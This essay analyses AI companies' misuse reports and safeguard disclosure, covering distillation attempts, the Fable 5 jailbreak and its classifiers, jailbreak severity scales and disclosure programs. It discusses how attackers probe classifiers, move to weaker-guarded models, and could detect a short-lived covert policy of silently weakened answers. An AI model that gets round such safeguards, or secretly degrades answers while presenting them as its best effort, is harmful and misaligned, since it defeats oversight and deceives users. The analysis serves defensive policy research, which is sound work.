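Anthropic describes the clearest case of displacement. It says researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to distill the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, its most capable generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, and Anthropic observed that they did so expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This matches the prediction of the models with neighboring sites and resembles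 the behavior of the burglars who looked for a house without an alarm. But Zhipu's researchers switched after running into the safeguards themselves, not after being banned or reading about the safeguards in a report.

It is usually harder to tell whether an attacker has moved to another company's models after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Someone who turns up at a second company after a ban may therefore have been using both companies' models all along.

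All these reports also leave out banned users who return undetected. A user the company never sees again may have given up, moved to an open model or learned to hide.

### What happened after companies were named

Anthropic's reports on distillation come closest to a test of publicity, because Anthropic named three Chinese companies and then looked for them again. It named them in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and all three also appear in the September report.

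| Company accused | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million between May and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count, but a service reselling access to American models through a shell company |

If Anthropic's attributions are right, being named in the February report did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot. (MiniMax's reselling service is undated, so it may predate the report.) Alibaba, which the report did not name, was evidently not deterred by the naming of the other three.

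The table does not show that publicity made things worse. The February counts cover an unstated period, and Anthropic's detection has changed since then. The September counts also include a different activity, in which Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers.

It is also unclear whether the companies learned anything from the February report. Anthropic mentioned in it some signs that had linked DeepSeek's accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If later accounts lacked those signs but still had others that Anthropic had not disclosed, the report would be the likely reason. Anthropic has not published that comparison. It says that distillers developed new techniques as its defenses improved, but they could have done so by trial and error.

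A much older exposure also seems to have had little effect. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories published an investigation of S2T, a company that sells surveillance tools. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform by or for S2T. The platform's capabilities were close to those the journalists had described.

There is one possible case of advertisement. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks. Anthropic says that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The timing fits advertisement, but there are other good explanations: models had improved, anyone could download software that did much the same thing, and the idea of letting an AI agent do more of the work is easy to come up with. It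 would be stronger evidence if attackers had copied an arbitrary detail that first appeared in the November report. None of the September cases mentions anyone who had read an earlier report.

### What two exposed hacking groups did

Security companies have been naming hackers for much longer than AI companies have, and one of them, the American company Mandiant, followed up after doing so. Its report *APT1* (February 2013) identified a hacking group as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army and exposed part of the infrastructure behind the group's attacks. China denied the accusation. Mandiant had no accounts to ban, so this case separates the effect of publication from the effect of a ban better than the AI cases do.

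The group went quiet at first. Softpedia's *Chinese Hackers Start Cleaning Their Tracks After Mandiant Report* quotes a Mandiant executive as saying it "just went bye-bye for now". A few months later, according to Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets*, it was operating at 60–70% of its earlier level, with new infrastructure but only slightly different malware, and had broken into some of the same victims again. But two months after the exposure, SecurityWeek reported that researchers at another company, Cyber Squared, had found the group's tactics unchanged.

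The following year, Mandiant compared the group's activity in 2013 with its activity in the previous three years. It did the same for APT12, a second Chinese group, which had reportedly hacked the New York Times. SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014) says that Mandiant measured activity by the sessions in which hackers controlled infected computers. Both groups resumed work late after the Chinese New Year holiday and then shifted to new infrastructure. The Hacker News (2014) adds that APT12 was back at its earlier level about 150 days after the Times published an article about it.

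The Diplomat (2014) reported that APT1 replaced only the infrastructure that Mandiant had exposed and kept using the rest. A group that feared further exposure would have had reason to replace everything, but APT1 seems to have used Mandiant's report as a list of what to replace. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that attackers learn from publicity.

Mandiant was following more than 20 such groups, and those the report did not name serve as a rough comparison. CRN's *Mandiant* gives the company's view that they were not directly affected. So the report apparently delayed the hackers it named but did not deter the rest.

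These findings have their own weaknesses. Mandiant could count only the sessions it could see, so a group that had moved to servers Mandiant didn't know about would look less active than it was. The group may also have paused because victims used the report to block its servers, not out of fear.

An AI company's report would probably affect the people it describes less than Mandiant's report affected APT1. APT1 first learned from the report how much Mandiant knew, whereas a banned user already knows that he has been caught. New accounts are also quicker to obtain than new servers. The operator of the biology platform returned within days, while APT1 took months. Publicly identifying an operation's websites and servers, as Anthropic did with the dating apps and the fake news sites, should disrupt the operation more than a ban alone, because the operator has to replace those too.

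AI may be making it easier for attackers to replace malware that defenders can recognize. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognized its malware, and to rebuild the malware whenever one did. Published descriptions of such a group's malware will go out of date sooner.

### Whether the reports are marketing

Some security professionals dismiss the reports as "marketing noise", according to Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*. Forrester, a research firm, agrees that they are marketing. Companies hesitate to adopt AI they do not trust, and the reports show a vendor catching and stopping misuse. But Forrester argues they are still worth reading, because only the companies that run the models can see how attackers use them.

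The companies' commercial interest is often obvious. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) summarizes the November tracker and promotes a Google security product. In its February report, Anthropic accuses its competitors and uses the accusations to argue for American export controls on chips. Commercial interest doesn't make the reports false, and Anthropic also admits failures, including a case in which its safeguards let misuse continue over many sessions.

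A second complaint is that outsiders can't check the claims. The National (2026) quotes a critic on X who said Anthropic's September report was more "stuff that cannot be verified". This is partly right. The accusations of distillation rest largely on account data that only Anthropic holds, although it says industry partners saw some of the same activity. But anyone can look at the fake news sites, and Anthropic matched some text written by Claude to posts by Russian state media.

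Others find the reports too thin to be useful. Forrester thinks it unfair to hold AI companies to the standards of the best security vendors, since security is not their main business. That point is fair, but it doesn't help a defender who needs to know what to block. Such a defender can use a list of domains but can't act on a statement that the company has strengthened its classifiers.

### Selected cases and no comparison group

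Anthropic says that its published cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The cases show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how common they are or whether they are increasing. For instance, AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the September report. Selecting novel cases would produce this pattern even if most attackers still used Claude only to answer questions.

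Anthropic briefly describes a less selective count. It examined 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If Anthropic repeated this count before and after each report and published the results, outsiders would have some basis for judging a trend.

There is also no comparison group of similar attackers whose cases stayed private. A company could create one by delaying publication of some cases. If it had banned 40 operations, it could publish 20 of them now, chosen at random, and the other 20 six months later, while privately warning victims and other companies about all 40 at once. If more of the unpublished operations than the published ones came back during those six months, publicity would have prevented some returns that the ban alone would not have. The company would still miss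 any operations that returned undetected, and it would not learn whether the reports deter other people who read them, since everyone can read them.

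## What AI developers publish about their safeguards

Misuse reports are mainly about attackers, but AI developers also describe their own defenses in safety policies, blog posts and system cards, which are the long safety documents that accompany new models. A developer can disclose that a safeguard exists, what it should block, how well it did in tests, how it works, and how people have got past it. Some of these facts are more useful to an attacker than others, so a developer need not treat them all the same way.

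### Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak. The order covered foreign nationals, and because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the episode, and the company's follow-up lists what the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block.

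These classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and responses. When one detects a dangerous request, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, in which "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
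| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

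Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only gets answers to requests within the margin unlocks nothing very dangerous. Anthropic classes Amazon's jailbreak as this kind because less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case the jailbroken model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same.

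Anthropic disclosed much less about test results. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Neither statement shows how often the classifiers would stop a jailbreak that nobody has reported. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and expects people to find more.

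### A severity scale that depends on publicity

The follow-up also contains a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, on which Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four properties of a jailbreak:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
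- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort he needs to turn it into a working attack
- how easily he can obtain it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it rates 0 whatever its other properties. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have rated well above 0, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

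A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and none if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Posting one online therefore raises its score even though the safeguard is no weaker. That makes sense as a measure of urgency, and Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how to respond. But the ratings could mislead as a public record of how badly safeguards have failed, because a developer that persuaded researchers to keep quiet would have its jailbreaks rated less severe. They also give an impatient researcher a reason to publish, since publication could get a faster response.

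### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and nine, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, define levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards.

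The companies have differed more in how they report tests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published in 2025 by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, found that OpenAI had reported dangerous capabilities for its o1 model both with and without safeguards, Anthropic had reported on versions of its models that seldom refused, and Google had reported on Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards.

FAR.AI's own tests show why both figures matter. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly, so a failure of its safeguards would have been less dangerous. All three models are long out of date. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a web page with its models' scores on several kinds of safety test, including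 jailbreaks. *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the page covers only "a subset" of its evaluations.

Besides publishing scores, OpenAI released two safety classifiers in October 2025, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that anyone can download and run. A business writes its rules in plain language and the classifier applies them. The release included the weights, the internal settings that determine how a classifier behaves, so attackers can study the classifiers on their own computers for as long as they like.

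In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) asked three researchers whether releasing the classifiers was wise. David Krueger said it would make it easier to develop ways around them and similar safeguards. Vasilios Mavroudis expected some short-term harm but more robust defenses in the long run. Robert Trager thought determined attackers would succeed anyway, because he and his colleagues had stumbled on a method that beat all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Developers could use the free classifiers to stop less determined people.

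The image experiments by Fenaux and colleagues give Krueger some support, because attackers did better when they prepared on a substitute defended like the target. An open classifier could serve as such a substitute, but Nolan's article includes no measurements of how well attacks on the classifier carry over to OpenAI's own products.

### Publication rules and redactions

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish on their websites a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

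A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk and send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office. They must publish only summaries, and only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

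Under both sets of rules, therefore, everyone can see a general account but only some people can see the details. Both also let developers withhold information for commercial reasons, not only to keep it from attackers. California requires a reason for each redaction, which at least helps readers tell the two motives apart.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, are another way to inform some people without informing everyone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore given a team from METR access much like its employees', and METR publishes the results.

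METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so these redactions were meant to keep information from competitors, not from people trying to get past safeguards.

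Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgment, but METR is free to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared a public report with a private version. It agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

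In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators.

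### The dispute over jailbreak reports

Jailbreaks are the AI equivalent of software flaws, but developers mostly do not follow coordinated disclosure rules when handling reports of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find a dangerous jailbreak often have no good way to report it.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into the program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programs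 they have for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, but the program doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programs to outside pressure after the export controls rather than to the severity of the risk. Another possible explanation is that a company can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model has revealed, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once they have spread.

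The main reason for confidentiality is that a published jailbreak could cause serious harm before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but point out that it justifies a delay of a few months, not permanent silence. They think the present agreements do more for companies' reputations. A defender of longer agreements could reply that a jailbreak fixed at one company may still work elsewhere, including on open models, which cannot be withdrawn once released. That is a reason to keep the exact prompts secret for longer, but also to tell other developers about them, which the agreements discourage.

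Google gives a different reason for staying out of such programs. It says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits, since a record of reported jailbreaks could help someone prove negligence.

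Their proposed agreement would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Eventually, the two authors want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, coordinate fixes and publish statistics. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and both authors work in a field where people get credit for publishing. They still ask for less than software researchers usually get, since the full prompts would stay secret.

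### Whether attackers can be deterred

In the guarded-site example, an attempt cost the burglar 3 and the prize was worth 10. Someone testing an AI model can make thousands of attempts for very little, and the usual penalty is a ban that he can evade with a new account. Deterrence then depends on how many attempts he needs to succeed.

Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model costs $1 and one in 10,000 succeeds. Finding a jailbreak then costs $10,000 on average. If one attempt in 50 leads to a ban and a new account costs $20, bans add 40 cents to each attempt and raise the total to $14,000. Doubling the rate of bans would raise it only to $18,000, while halving the success rate would raise it to $28,000. A developer with mild penalties therefore deters people mainly by making its safeguards hard to beat, and publicity helps only if it convinces people that they are. Bans would matter more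 if access depended on a verified identity that was hard to replace.

Anthropic claims that successful jailbreaks already take a great deal of effort because of its classifiers. Some attackers seem to respond to strong safeguards, as Zhipu's researchers did when they gave up on Fable 5 and turned to models with weaker safeguards. But claims of strength also attract challengers. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

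### Whether attackers learn and share

The $14,000 in the example is the cost to the first person who finds a jailbreak. If that person posts it, everyone else can use it almost free. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They also cite research by one of them that only combined simple, already public techniques. It found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in two of four leading models, and each jailbreak worked on a wide range of harmful requests.

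Swire expects hidden defenses to fail under these conditions, because attackers can return as often as they like and tell others what they learned. Keeping a classifier's coverage secret would achieve little, since anyone can discover it by sending requests. Account monitoring is harder to discover this way because it leaves no trace in the model's reply. Anthropic discloses that it looks for patterns of misuse after the fact but does not say what those patterns are, which fits Swire's view that surveillance stays secret longer than traps.

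### How fast safeguards change

Details about a classifier can go out of date within weeks. Anthropic trained and tested its response to Amazon's jailbreak in less than three weeks. In early August it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier, which at launch had blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version switched users to the weaker model about 85% less often in tests, while still blocking questions on subjects such as virology and toxicology.

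Anthropic explained that its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules that separate permitted from restricted content, then used the rules to generate new training data and retrained the classifier. That explanation should stay accurate for much longer than a list of what the classifier missed in July. It also gives attackers less to use, because it does not identify specific mistakes.

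Frequent changes protect a secret only if attackers cannot keep up, and it is easy to probe each new version. Some failures also last, and Anthropic's severity scale allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix.

### Who else gains from disclosure

Users benefit from knowing what a developer blocks. A security engineer who reads that Fable 5 should refuse penetration testing can use another tool instead of repeatedly rephrasing the request. Users who see a notice that their request was blocked can also report false alarms.

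A shared scale for rating jailbreaks gives governments a basis for proportionate decisions. In June 2026, officials had to decide how serious one jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to rate it. A shared scale might have prevented the suspension of Fable 5 or supported it. Anthropic, which could not offer the model for almost three weeks, has an obvious interest in a scale that would rate that jailbreak low. Anthropic has also promised to send the government new safeguards for independent testing, which does not require publishing anything.

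Rival developers can find weaknesses and copy good defenses. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the new classifier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every useful way to test a model. If publication helps weaker developers improve their safeguards, attackers will also have fewer poorly protected models to use. But a company with the best safeguards may prefer to keep that advantage, so its interests can differ from the public's, as the warehouse owner's did from her neighbor's.

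### Safeguards that hide when they act

An outright bluff would be a poor choice for an AI developer. Suppose an attacker is 80% sure that a model has a classifier that stops 99% of harmful requests, and 20% sure that it has none. If his first harmful request succeeds, his confidence that the classifier exists falls to about 4%. A reported burglary weakened belief in the sign at the guarded site much less, because real guards sometimes failed too.

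When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests related to building the most advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It disclosed the policy and hid only which answers were affected, as a police force might announce its patrols but not their locations. But each weakened answer also looked like the model's best effort, so it was a false signal.

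The policy lasted about a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes objections from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologized and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that "visible safeguards can be probed", so they take longer to get right. The company also said that an invisible safeguard could be narrower, with few false alarms.

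*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives arguments for and against keeping the safeguards silent. Automated searches for jailbreaks use each refusal as feedback, which a silent safeguard doesn't give them. But users can't report false alarms that they can't see, and the safeguard could spread to other subjects without anyone noticing. Commenters disagreed about whether the safeguard would have fooled serious attackers. One expected a well-funded team to recognize the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that a team that had never seen the full model at work would have nothing to compare them with.

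A rough calculation suggests that both were partly right. Suppose a fifth of normal answers are poor and three-fifths of weakened ones are. One poor answer is weak evidence, but someone who knew these rates could tell normal answers from weakened ones about 97% of the time using 20 test questions. A patient team could therefore detect the safeguard even if the developer stayed silent, but silence would make an automated search take far more questions, because the team would need about 20 to find out whether each attempt had worked.

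Honest users would need to run the same tests to rule out sabotage, and few would bother. Anthropic's low estimate of affected traffic was also less reassuring because it expected that traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers, and an AI researcher could not tell whether her own organization was one of them.

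### What this implies for each kind of information

There is a clear case for disclosing that a safeguard exists, because attackers find out from their first blocked request and the knowledge may deter people who were only hoping for an easy answer. The system card disclosed even the silent safeguard, so the disagreement was about whether users should know when it acts. Keeping that secret has a security benefit, but Anthropic decided that the benefit was not worth the loss of trust.

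Publishing what a safeguard is meant to block also helps users more than attackers, if the developer describes categories and not the exact boundary. Willison and other critics of Fable 5 mostly wanted Anthropic to loosen its restrictions rather than disclose less about them.

Test results are useful to customers and governments, who cannot easily repeat the tests. Good results may deter attackers and poor results may attract them, though attackers who can easily test models themselves will probably find the weak ones anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt results that companies grade themselves, since a company has reason to play down its failures. Good results from independent tests would be more believable, because a developer with weak safeguards could not easily match them.

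The premises support publishing a safeguard's general design but conflict on whether to publish its weights. Trager's case for releasing the weights depends on determined attackers succeeding anyway. That was plausible for the safeguards of 2025, but at the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that worked on Fable 5 across a wide range of harmful requests. The harder a classifier is to beat, the more an attacker would gain from a copy of it, so Krueger's worry becomes more serious as safeguards improve.

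Known failures call for the most caution, because a working jailbreak gives an attacker immediate access and spreads easily. The premises favor telling the developer, other affected developers and governments first, then publishing a general description after the fix. This is close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose and to Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks. It conflicts with the permanent silence that OpenAI and Anthropic require for weapons-related jailbreaks. If Google is right that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, publication might have to wait longer, but governments and other developers would need to know even sooner.
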